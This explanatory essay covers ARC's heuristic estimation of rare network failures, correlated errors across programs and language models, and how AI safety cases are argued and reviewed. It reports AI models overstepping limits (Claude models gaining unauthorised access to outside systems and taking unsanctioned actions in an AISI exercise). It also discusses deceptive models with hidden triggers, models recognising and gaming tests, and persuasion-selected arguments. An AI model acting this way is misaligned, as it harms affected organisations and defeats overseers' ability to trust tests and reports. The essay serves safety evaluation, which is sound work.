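Cumulant propagation starts from normal distributions and tracks the simplest departures from them, but specific higher-order relations can matter much more in a trained network. Suppose training produces three units that are each +1 or −1 half the time, with the third always equal to the product of the first two. Any two of them are independent, so all the covariances are zero. A second-order method would estimate the average product of the three as 0, although the product is always 1. Such a relation would be extremely unlikely with random weights, but training would produce it if it improved the outputs.

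ARC compares its plan to a proof by induction. The base case is a random network, since every network begins with random weights. The next task is to update the explanation after each step of training, so that it specifies which higher-order relations the estimator should track. ARC would accept using as much computation on the explanation as on the training. By 2025 it had made partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer where only the second set of weights is trained, but it has not published a method that works on trained networks in general.

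### Tiny trained networks

ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 weights. The family ARC has studied most is trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. In a list of two, this is the position of the smaller number, and a network with ten weights gets it wrong about once in 13,000 tries.

ARC can derive this error rate from the weights. The network's answer depends on the sign of a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where x₀ and x₁ are the two numbers and the positive coefficients a₀ and a₁ take different values in six regions of the plane. In four regions, ARC only needs to know which coefficient is larger to show that the network is always right. In the other two, the network would be perfect only if the coefficients were equal, and they differ by about one part in 2,048. The network therefore errs only in a sliver covering about 1/(2π × 2,048) of the plane,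 or one part in 13,000.

To judge whether this is a full explanation, ARC uses surprise accounting, which measures surprise in bits. A result with a probability of 1/2 counts as one bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 as ten. The total includes every surprising fact the explanation relies on, plus any remaining surprise about the network's performance. Here, the signs and sizes of the weights account for 14 bits, the comparisons in four regions for 4, and the two near-equalities for about 22. Almost nothing remains unexplained, so the total is about 40 bits.

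ARC considers a network fully understood if the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation used to select it in training. It thinks 40 bits is plausible for this network, but it didn't measure how much optimisation the training had done. The standard excludes explanations that merely list every case, because the number of regions grows exponentially in deeper networks and such a list would soon contain far more surprising facts than the weights could account for.

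The largest network that ARC more or less fully understands has 32 weights. A network with a billion weights is about 30 million times larger. The 32-weight network handles lists of three numbers and is right 98.5 per cent of the time. ARC used approximate symmetries to shorten the analysis, and its estimate of the network's accuracy was roughly as efficient as sampling. The next network that ARC studied closely has 432 weights, handles lists of ten and is right 95.3 per cent of the time. ARC worked out what five of its 16 hidden units do. For example, one approximately stores the largest number so far, excluding the latest. Most of the other units have too many strong connections to separate in this way, and ARC could not use what it knew to estimate the network's accuracy well. It says that matching sampling on this network would be a "major research breakthrough".

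### Rare outputs of language models

ARC had already tried to estimate the probability of rare outputs from small trained language models with one to four layers (Hilton 2025, *Low probability estimation*). ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* describes the task as finding the probability that a model's top choice for the next word fragment is one it almost never picks.

One approach, activation extrapolation, fits a simple distribution to the numbers inside a model and uses it to estimate how often the model would produce a rare output. Importance sampling runs the model on inputs chosen to make that output more likely, then corrects the estimate for that choice. Activation extrapolation gave more accurate estimates than ordinary sampling, but importance sampling was the most accurate.

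Importance sampling needs a way to find inputs that come closer to producing the rare output, and this weakness matters for safety. Hilton gives the example of a deceptive model that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032. If the model's behaviour on other inputs gives no sign of the trigger, a search guided by that behaviour could miss it. A method that analyses the weights might not miss it, but no such method has yet done better than importance sampling on trained language models.

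### Is there one kind of reasoning here?

A researcher who spent about three months on a work trial at ARC came to think its programme was based on a confusion. ARC wants a single theory that covers both proofs and statistical estimates, but the researcher saw these as separate subjects that both apply to examples such as twin primes. Simple statistical models often work in mathematics, as they do in nature. The researcher argued that this doesn't mean logic and statistics share an underlying theory, just as chemistry and information theory don't share one merely because both fields study DNA.

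The critic later withdrew part of the objection after a conversation with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Suppose a circuit outputs 0 on every input anyone has tried. It might check cases of the Riemann hypothesis and output 1 only if one fails, in which case the full reason it outputs 0 is a theorem. Or it might output 1 only if a scrambling function produces a hundred zeros in a row, which has a probability of about 2^(−100) for a given input, in which case the reason is statistical. If every surprising property of a circuit has a reason, a theory of such reasons has to include both kinds, and some circuits will need a mixture.

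Other parts of the criticism are still valid. Cryptography can hide the reason for a circuit's behaviour from anyone without a secret key, and Gödel's theorem implies that some true statements about programs have no proof, so no method can find every reason. The critic also thought twin primes were a misleading introduction to the subject, and wanted ARC to study particular systems instead of universal questions.

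ARC has since moved in that direction, and its results on random networks show that the statistical half of the programme can produce useful methods. These results don't test whether the two halves belong together, because cumulant propagation never has to combine a theorem about a network's structure with an estimate of what remains. A researcher at ARC concedes that it doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem in which an estimator has to account for structure, and says that continued failure to find one would be a serious warning sign. The same researcher claims only that when a heuristic argument fails, a better argument will explain why. This is weaker than ARC's stated expectation in 2022 that people who looked for such an explanation would find it within months or years.

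### Primes and trained weights

The primes are a fixed object that nobody designed. Their departures from randomness come from a few sources, such as divisibility by small primes, and mathematicians who learned about these sources could use that knowledge in one problem after another. Random networks are easier to estimate than the primes because their weights are independent by construction and there is no hidden structure to overlook.

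Trained networks are different from both, because training selects weights for their combined effect. In the ten-weight network, two pairs of coefficients agree to one part in 2,048, which would be a remarkable coincidence if the weights were random. A trained network is more like the best solution to Erdős's problem about sets with distinct sums, which also looks impossible under the presumption of independence. The researcher at ARC similarly distinguishes a model from the data it receives. Sampling the data is safe because nothing has optimised the world to mislead us, but training has optimised the model's weights to look good to us and may have optimised them to fool us.

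Even so, a trained network may be only partly structured. Wu and colleagues suggest splitting its weights into a structured part that training selected and a random remainder, much as Granville removed the multiples of small primes before treating the remaining numbers as random. Researchers can also record every step of the training that produced the weights, an advantage number theorists lack. But Granville needed only one well-known fact about numbers, which applied to all the primes at once. The structured part of a large network may contain a vast number of separate facts, and another training run could produce different ones.

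## What if failures share a cause or the arguments are picked to persuade?

Any estimate of how often a trained network will fail has to leave out some of the network's structure. This may have little effect on an average, but it can make an estimate badly wrong when the estimate comes from multiplying several small probabilities.

### One cause behind three conditions

ARC's catastrophe that needs three independent one-in-a-million conditions has a probability of 10^(−18). Now add a common cause, such as a rare phrase in the input, that produces all three conditions at once with probability 10^(−8). Then

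P(catastrophe) ≈ 10^(−8) + 10^(−18)

The answer is ten billion times higher, but the probability of each separate condition has risen only from 1 in a million to 1.01 in a million.

Measuring the separate conditions more carefully would be a very poor way to find the cause. Each condition would occur about once in a million runs, so detecting a 1 per cent rise in that rate would take roughly 10 billion runs. By then, the catastrophe itself would have happened about 100 times. A heuristic estimator could correct its answer if somebody pointed out the cause, but until then the presumption of independence would keep the estimate at 10^(−18).

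### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Software engineers tested this kind of assumption in the 1980s. Critical machines often carry duplicate parts, because parts that wear out seldom fail at the same moment. N-version programming applies the idea to software. Several people write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority output. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, a report from a NASA-led team, points out that the success of duplicate hardware doesn't show that the method will work for software, because software faults are design mistakes.

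In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students worked from the same specification and agreed not to discuss it. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared their outputs with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

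The programs were very good individually. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07 per cent. If the programs had failed independently at their observed rates, we would expect two or more to fail on the same case about 126 times, but this happened 1,255 times. We would expect three or more to fail together less than once, but this happened 704 times. One pair of programs from different universities failed together 325 times, compared with about two expected under independence.

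Several students had made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds the numbers. Others overlooked one of the ways three points can lie on a line. Knight and Leveson thought that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so that people working separately make mistakes in the same places.

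Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three former students disputed the result. They called the programming process casual and the testing inadequate, and argued that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs had failed less often than those in the critics' own experiments, where failure rates were available. The critics had also counted identical faults, although different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The best evidence came from the NASA-led team, which included one of the critics. It tested 20 programs written by a method close to the one the critics recommended, and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. In 2005, another of the critics still called fault correlation a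 "debatable topic" in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, a paper by Cai, Lyu and Vouk.

Taking a majority vote among three of Knight and Leveson's programs still cut the average failure rate from 0.0007 to 0.00004, or about 18-fold. If the programs had failed independently, the reduction would have been more than 600-fold.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of students. They used the original specification and admitted 48 programs, written in three programming languages by agents running models from several companies. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, while 115 such cases would have been expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the agents made the same mistake, drawing the circle that passes through three points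 when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them.

Voting helped here too, lowering the average number of failures from 387 for one program to 131 for a group of three. The worst single program failed 10,469 times and the worst group 419 times. Within each of the three languages, programs also failed together on 419 cases. Voting had removed the errors peculiar to one program but left the shared ones. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test of twelve models on 224 programming problems in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They found that voting among five programs achieved 44 per cent of the gain that independence would have allowed, and less than 30 per cent when all the programs came from one model.

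### Errors that language models share

Developers often use one language model to check another, but the check is only informative if the two make different mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of three companies' models on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The correlation among human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3.

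Better models may not solve this problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong.

How much a correlation matters depends on how common the errors are. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested how often two models both accept the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, then

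P(both accept) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose each model accepts 20 per cent of false claims and the correlation is 0.3. Both models would accept the same false claim 4 per cent of the time if their errors were independent, and the correlation adds another 4.8 percentage points. Lowering the correlation a little therefore reduces shared errors only modestly. Gorbett and colleagues observed roughly this. With one method of reading the models' internal states, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared errors fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another method, the rate rose slightly.

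For rare failures, the second term dominates. In the catastrophe example, any two conditions have a correlation of only 0.01, yet the first term is 10^(−12) and the second is 10^(−8). The tests on language models measured common errors, so we can't tell from them how strongly one-in-a-million errors are correlated. But even a correlation far below any found in those tests would make a calculation that assumes independence useless.

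Gorbett and colleagues also propose a partial check that works when nobody knows the right answers. They give both models a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72". If both models accept both claims, they share an error. The check misses cases where both models get the pair exactly backwards, because their answers are still consistent.

### True arguments that mislead

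An argument may omit a common cause by accident or because its writer chose to leave it out. Christiano and colleagues show that selectively chosen facts can mislead a heuristic estimator even when every fact is true.

Let A, B and C each be +1 or −1, with no reason to favor either value. The best estimate of A + B + C is 0. If someone proves that A = 1, the estimate should rise to 1. But if B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, and the proof has moved the estimate in the wrong direction.

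With three numbers this might happen by bad luck, but with more, somebody can do it deliberately. The sum of a million such numbers is typically within about 1,000 of zero. About half of them are +1, so someone who reported only those could raise the estimate to about 500,000 without saying anything false.

An obvious remedy is to let an opponent argue the other side. Christiano and colleagues give an example in which this fails as well. Consider the infinite sum

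X = f(1)/1^s + f(2)/2^s + f(3)/3^s + …

where s is a constant between 1/2 and 1. Each f(x) is 2 with probability 1/3 and −1 with probability 2/3, so its average is zero. The sum almost certainly has a finite value, and for s = 2/3 that value is typically within about 3 of zero.

Two debaters take turns revealing one term each. One wants a high estimate and always reveals the earliest remaining 2, while the other always reveals the earliest remaining −1. The 2s are half as common as the −1s, so in round k the first debater's term is at about position 3k and the second's is at about 1.5k. Later terms are smaller, but not by enough to cancel the advantage of a 2 over a −1. For s = 2/3, round k raises the estimate by about 0.2/k^(2/3), and these increases add up to infinity. The estimate is about 5.5 after 1,000 rounds and about 59 after a million.

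The problem is how the debaters choose the terms. Someone who evaluated the first 2,000 terms in order, the same number as in 1,000 rounds of debate, would typically be off by only about 0.7.

A proof of the final claim doesn't have this weakness. The proof that A = 1 also proves that A + B + C is at least −1, no matter who supplied the proof or what they left out. Only the estimate that the sum is 1 depends on the values of B and C.

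### Arguments from developers and AI systems

A developer who wants to deploy a model could report the probability of each of the three conditions but leave out their common cause. A reviewer who rechecked the figures would find them right to within about 1 per cent, and could multiply them to get 10^(−18). An opponent who knew about the common cause could refute that estimate with a single argument. Debate is therefore more promising when one decisive fact has been left out and the opponent has enough access to the model to find it. It is less promising when the answer depends on many small considerations and one side's are easier to present.

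An argument written by an AI system can be selective even if the system isn't trying to deceive anyone. If training rewarded the system for arguments that reviewers accepted, it may have learned to include the considerations that persuade them and omit the rest. Asking another model to look for omissions may not help much if both models tend to miss the same things.

Christiano and colleagues conclude that a reader of untrusted arguments also has to consider how they were chosen. If a developer searched for the strongest argument that a model is safe, a weak argument is evidence that the search found nothing stronger. A heuristic estimator can't take this into account, because it receives the arguments without information about where they came from. Fixing the questions before anyone knows the answers would limit the developer's choice, just as evaluating the terms of the series in order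 does.

ARC's later plan to build an explanation alongside training also depends on trusting the explanation's source, because the estimator doesn't have to verify the explanation. In ARC's example, a training process tries many random networks and keeps one that, by chance, fails unusually often. The procedure that builds the explanation could record this but couldn't give a short proof of it, so the estimator would have to accept the record unchecked. Checking such statements could multiply the estimator's running time by the size of the network, which ARC doesn't expect to be feasible in practice. The plan therefore gives little protection if a developer can alter the procedure or replace the explanation.

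### Badly behaved quantities

Christiano and colleagues reply that the problem seems to be confined to "poorly behaved" quantities. The debate over the series goes wrong because its terms, ignoring their signs, add up to infinity, so either side always has more terms to cite. If s were 2, all the terms after the first thousand could together move the estimate by at most 0.002, and the debate would soon settle. They also think an estimate remains reasonable when nobody has selected the arguments. They admit that a subtler version of the problem that affected arbitrary quantities would call their whole project into question.

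Nobody has yet defined "well behaved" precisely enough to test whether a network's failure probability qualifies. Lying between 0 and 1 isn't enough to make a probability well behaved. Christiano and colleagues construct a quantity that provably lies between −1 and 1, yet selected arguments can keep swinging its estimate from one end of that range to the other forever. Even for a finite sum, the estimate may not settle until the estimator has evaluated a large fraction of the terms. A large network has far too many possible relations between its parts to examine, so if the same is true of its estimate, selected arguments could mislead a reviewer throughout the review.

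## What can a safety case without proof claim?

Developers release AI models without proof that they are safe, and without the heuristic estimators that ARC hopes to build. They test each model, and some publish an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. How much they can claim depends on how much of the argument rests on test results and how much on an explanation of them.

### Risk reports

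Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, described the risk that Anthropic's deployed models might act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic also published an internal review of the report and an independent one by METR, a non-profit that assesses risks from AI models.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which had grown to 186 pages by August 2026, divides its case about misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend, into eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they hide. Another is that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary, notes that the rating for misalignment risk rose from "very low" to "low".

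Anthropic gives four grounds for thinking that unnoticed misalignment is unlikely: experience with earlier models, experience with adversarially designed training, the way it trained the current models, and tests of their alignment. In its headings, it calls such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" on each ground and "very unlikely" overall. This is reasonable if the grounds are largely independent. But if models recognise tests and behave well in them, both the record of earlier models and the tests of current ones will look too good. Anthropic lists this as a limitation of its case, saying that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

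In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's best guess that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light and relied only on the internal version of the report.

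A safety argument based on limited capability stops holding as models improve. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that one such argument, in the February 2026 edition, did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), reviewing the August edition, agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

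The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has worked out in more detail what such arguments should contain. In 2024 its researchers published a template for arguing that a model cannot do serious harm through hacking. Someone using the template lists the ways an attack could happen, chooses tasks that stand in for each, and relies on the model's failure at those tasks as evidence. A sketch from 2025 assumes that a model may be hostile, and a team of testers plays the model's part to find out whether monitoring and restrictions would stop it. Neither argument requires explaining how the network works.

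Practice is still far from these templates. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not make structured, standardised safety claims that others could cleanly verify or refute. She adds that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and that good scores on alignment benchmarks may only show that a model learned during training to game them.

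### What an explanation can add

Passing a test is weak evidence of safety if a dangerous model would also have passed. The blogger nostalgebraist made this point about the system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model. Although nostalgebraist doubted that the model was dangerous, very little of that doubt came from the card, because a deceptive model might have produced the same results.

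Bayes's formula shows how much an internal examination could add. Suppose an honest model passes a test 99 per cent of the time and a deceptive one 95 per cent. A pass multiplies the odds that the model is honest by only 1.04. Suppose also that a detector that reads the network's internal activity flags 80 per cent of deceptive models and 5 per cent of honest ones. If it doesn't flag a model, the odds that the model is honest are multiplied by 4.75.

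Researchers have some evidence that examining a model's internals helps. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams could study its weights and training data, and all three succeeded, partly by using interpretability, the study of what the numbers inside a network represent. The fourth could only send the model requests and read its answers, and it failed. Later that year, Anthropic's researchers weakened the internal signals that Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed to use to recognise tests, and the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests. This kind of experiment bears on nostalgebraist's objection because it helps researchers estimate how much a model's good behaviour in tests depends on recognising them.

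However, nobody can measure the 80 per cent in the example for the models that matter most. Researchers can measure how often a detector finds deception they have planted, but deception that arises on its own during training may look different inside the network.

ARC wants explanations so that it can estimate how likely a model is to produce catastrophic outputs. In its starting scheme, a search looks for inputs that make such outputs likely, while training makes them as unlikely as possible. Random samples would soon stop turning up catastrophes, so the scheme would need a heuristic estimator that works from an explanation of the network. That explanation might be as hard for a person to read as the network itself. The scheme also needs a program that recognises catastrophic outputs, and a model more capable than that program might fool it.

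### A claim of one in a billion

Suppose a developer claims that a model does serious harm on at most one request in a billion, and has run it on a million random requests without a failure. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is

(1 − p)^1,000,000 ≈ e^(−1,000,000p)

This is 5 per cent when p is about 3 in a million, so the test rules out higher rates with 95 per cent confidence. In general, N clean samples give a bound of about 3/N. The developer claims a failure rate about 3,000 times lower than the test's bound. For a model that answers a billion requests a day, the test is consistent with up to about 3,000 failures a day, rather than the one a day that the developer claims as a maximum.

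The test barely distinguishes between low failure rates. The chance of seeing no failures is 90 per cent if the rate is one in 10 million, and 99.9 per cent if it is one in a billion. The remaining factor of 3,000 has to come from an explanation of why the model fails so rarely.

Let d be the chance that this explanation is wrong. If it is wrong, only the test is left, and the failure rate could be as high as 3 in a million. The expected rate could then be as high as

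(1 − d) × 10^(−9) + d × 3 × 10^(−6)

With d at 10 per cent, this comes to about 300 in a billion, and with d at 1 per cent, about 31 in a billion. An explanation that people trust at 99 per cent can therefore improve on the test by at most a factor of about 100, however low a failure rate it implies. Even reaching 2 in a billion requires d to be about one in 3,000. In practice, a track record can't justify that much confidence, because by the same 3/N rule it would take about 9,000 explanations of the same kind, all correct, to show that fewer than one in 3,000 is wrong.

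The bound of 3 in a million also assumes that reviewers would notice every failure. If they caught only half, it would double to 6 in a million. Overlooking a whole category of cases can make the bound even less accurate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 transcripts that found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The search had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and that review found nothing else as severe.

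Failures can also be common in situations that random requests rarely produce. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes an AISI hacking exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 had internet access but not the usual cyber safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. If one request in a million put a model in a situation like this, the overall failure rate would be about 200 in a billion, far above the claim. A million random requests would still have an 81 per cent chance of producing no failure.

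Ordinary use provides much larger samples. At a billion requests a day, users would supply the 3 billion clean samples needed for the claim in three days. METR (2026) relied partly on weeks of deployment without major incidents when it reviewed Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk was very low but called several of the supporting claims weak. Evidence from deployment is available only after release, and it covers only failures that are detected.

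A developer can also claim less. In 2025 Marie Buhl and three colleagues at AISI sketched a safety case for an AI system that does safety research and learns honesty through debate, in which copies of the system argue against each other before a human judge. They argue only that the system would be honest in most of its answers, and that people would use it where a few bad answers could not do great harm. If people could reliably check the answers, a sample of 3,000 with no errors would support an error rate of one in a thousand. The safety case then depends on the claim that occasional errors are harmless, which would be false if the system saved its errors for when they would do the most damage.

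### The case for putting tests first

Some researchers doubt that explanations of large networks deserve even 90 per cent confidence, and think that behavioural testing should be the main evidence. In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how a model arrived at particular answers and reported satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The same year, a Google DeepMind team found that sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for splitting a network's activity into readable parts, were worse at detecting harmful requests than a much simpler classifier trained on the same activity.

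Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argued in 2025 that interpretability would not reliably find deception. Finding a deceptive mechanism is important evidence, but a researcher who finds none can't tell whether there is none or it is in a part of the network that nobody understands. Nanda didn't think behavioural tests were reliable either, and wanted developers to use both methods.

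Tests can also reveal problems nobody has thought of. AISI and Anthropic found the hacking incidents by looking at what the models had done, without needing a theory of why. This supports relying mainly on tests for failures common enough to turn up in them, but it doesn't close the gap of 3,000 for very rare failures.

An explanation can help developers find rare failures at little risk if they use it to choose their tests. If it suggests that a certain type of request is dangerous, they can run a million requests of that type. If the explanation is wrong, they have only wasted some computing. If they had instead used it to lower their estimate of the failure rate, the mistake could have hidden thousands of failures a day.

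### Proof as an alternative

In 2024 David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others proposed an approach they called guaranteed safe AI, which has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, and a specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a checkable certificate that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. The certificate may give an upper limit on the probability of harm. The verifier could check each plan or program the system's neural network produces before anyone uses it, so the certificate need not cover the network itself.

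Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company and its partner Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. They started from fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of random inputs to see whether it crashes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that each proof covers every input under 64 MB and shows that the program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion. There are more than 10^(150,000,000) such inputs. The proof checker Rocq verified the proofs, and the project took a few weeks. An earlier team had needed 20 person-years to verify seL4, an operating system kernel. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years, so the random tests had missed real errors.

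Proofs about trained networks have not advanced nearly as far. Jason Gross and Rajashree Agrawal, who both worked on the software project, had earlier led a 2024 study of compact proofs. They and their colleagues trained 151 tiny networks to pick the largest number in a short list, then proved lower bounds on the networks' accuracy. There are only 16.8 million possible lists of four numbers below 64, so a computer can check them all. Proofs shorter than that check have to use some understanding of the weights, and the better the understanding, the higher the accuracy they could guarantee.

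The main obstacle was small, patternless errors that build up from one step to the next. A proof has to allow for all of them having the same sign. If there are a million errors of size 1, the worst total is a million, whereas a heuristic argument that treats them as independent gives a typical total of about 1,000. For a large network, the accuracy a proof can guarantee could easily be too low to be useful, even if the network is very accurate.

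People who object to relying on proof usually say that a proof covers only its specification. The proofs about the 123 libraries assume a single-threaded program, a fixed amount of memory and a mathematical model of Linux running on a RISC-V processor. As EconoTimes points out, they don't show that the libraries have no other bugs. For example, an image decoder could produce the wrong picture every time without crashing. This problem is worse for a chatbot because honesty has no formal definition.

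Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, accepts that when proofs become easy to produce, the difficulty will move to the specification, but argues that writing a specification is much easier than writing a proof. It doesn't matter if an AI system produces nonsense while searching for a proof, because the proof checker rejects any invalid proof. A specification is also usually far shorter than the proof or the program, so reviewers know where to look for a mistake, whereas the structure that a heuristic argument overlooks could be anywhere.

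This reply is strong for software and for the barriers that developers put around a model, but someone still has to think of the right property to prove. In the four incidents that Anthropic reported, the model had been told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it. A proof that no message could reach the internet might have prevented this if its assumptions included the actual network settings, but a proof that the surrounding software never crashes would not have. The calculation with d applies here too, with d as the chance that the specification or the world model is wrong.

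### Questions for a reviewer

A reviewer who receives a safety case without a proof can start by asking whether each claim is about typical or rare behaviour. Researchers disagree about which matters more for catastrophic risk. In *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?* (RohanS, 2026), Rohan Subramani gives about a 90 per cent chance that current AI systems do roughly what people intend on the vast majority of inputs, but thinks that misbehaviour on the tiny remainder could make a catastrophe more than 10 per cent likely. Owen Cotton-Barratt replies that most of the risk comes from systems that consistently have bad large-scale goals. If Cotton-Barratt is right, evidence about typical behaviour is more useful than the one-in-a-billion example suggests, though a system that hides its goals could still pass the tests.

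The reviewer should also ask whether this kind of explanation has made exact predictions that somebody then checked. An explanation of why a model refuses dangerous requests should predict in advance how often the model will comply after researchers disable the mechanism the explanation identifies. A prediction of 12 per cent that matches the test result is much better evidence than an explanation that fits results already known. For claims about rare behaviour, the predictions must also be about rare behaviour. Researchers could test this by planting triggers of known frequency in some models and asking the people who produce the explanations to estimate those frequencies, without telling them which models have triggers.

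A safety case is stronger if a second derivation reaches the same conclusion from different assumptions. In physics, the Imry–Ma argument was valuable because it shared so few assumptions with the calculation it contradicted. Here, the two derivations could be an analysis of a model's weights and a test of its behaviour. Their agreement is weaker evidence if the same AI system interprets the weights and grades the test, since it could make the same mistake in both.

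Finally, the reviewer needs to know who chose the arguments and what they left out. Jurkovic and colleagues saw examples that Anthropic withheld from its public report, which led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither. For the review that followed in November, METR had access to much more non-public data. Anthropic could still redact it, but METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted information.
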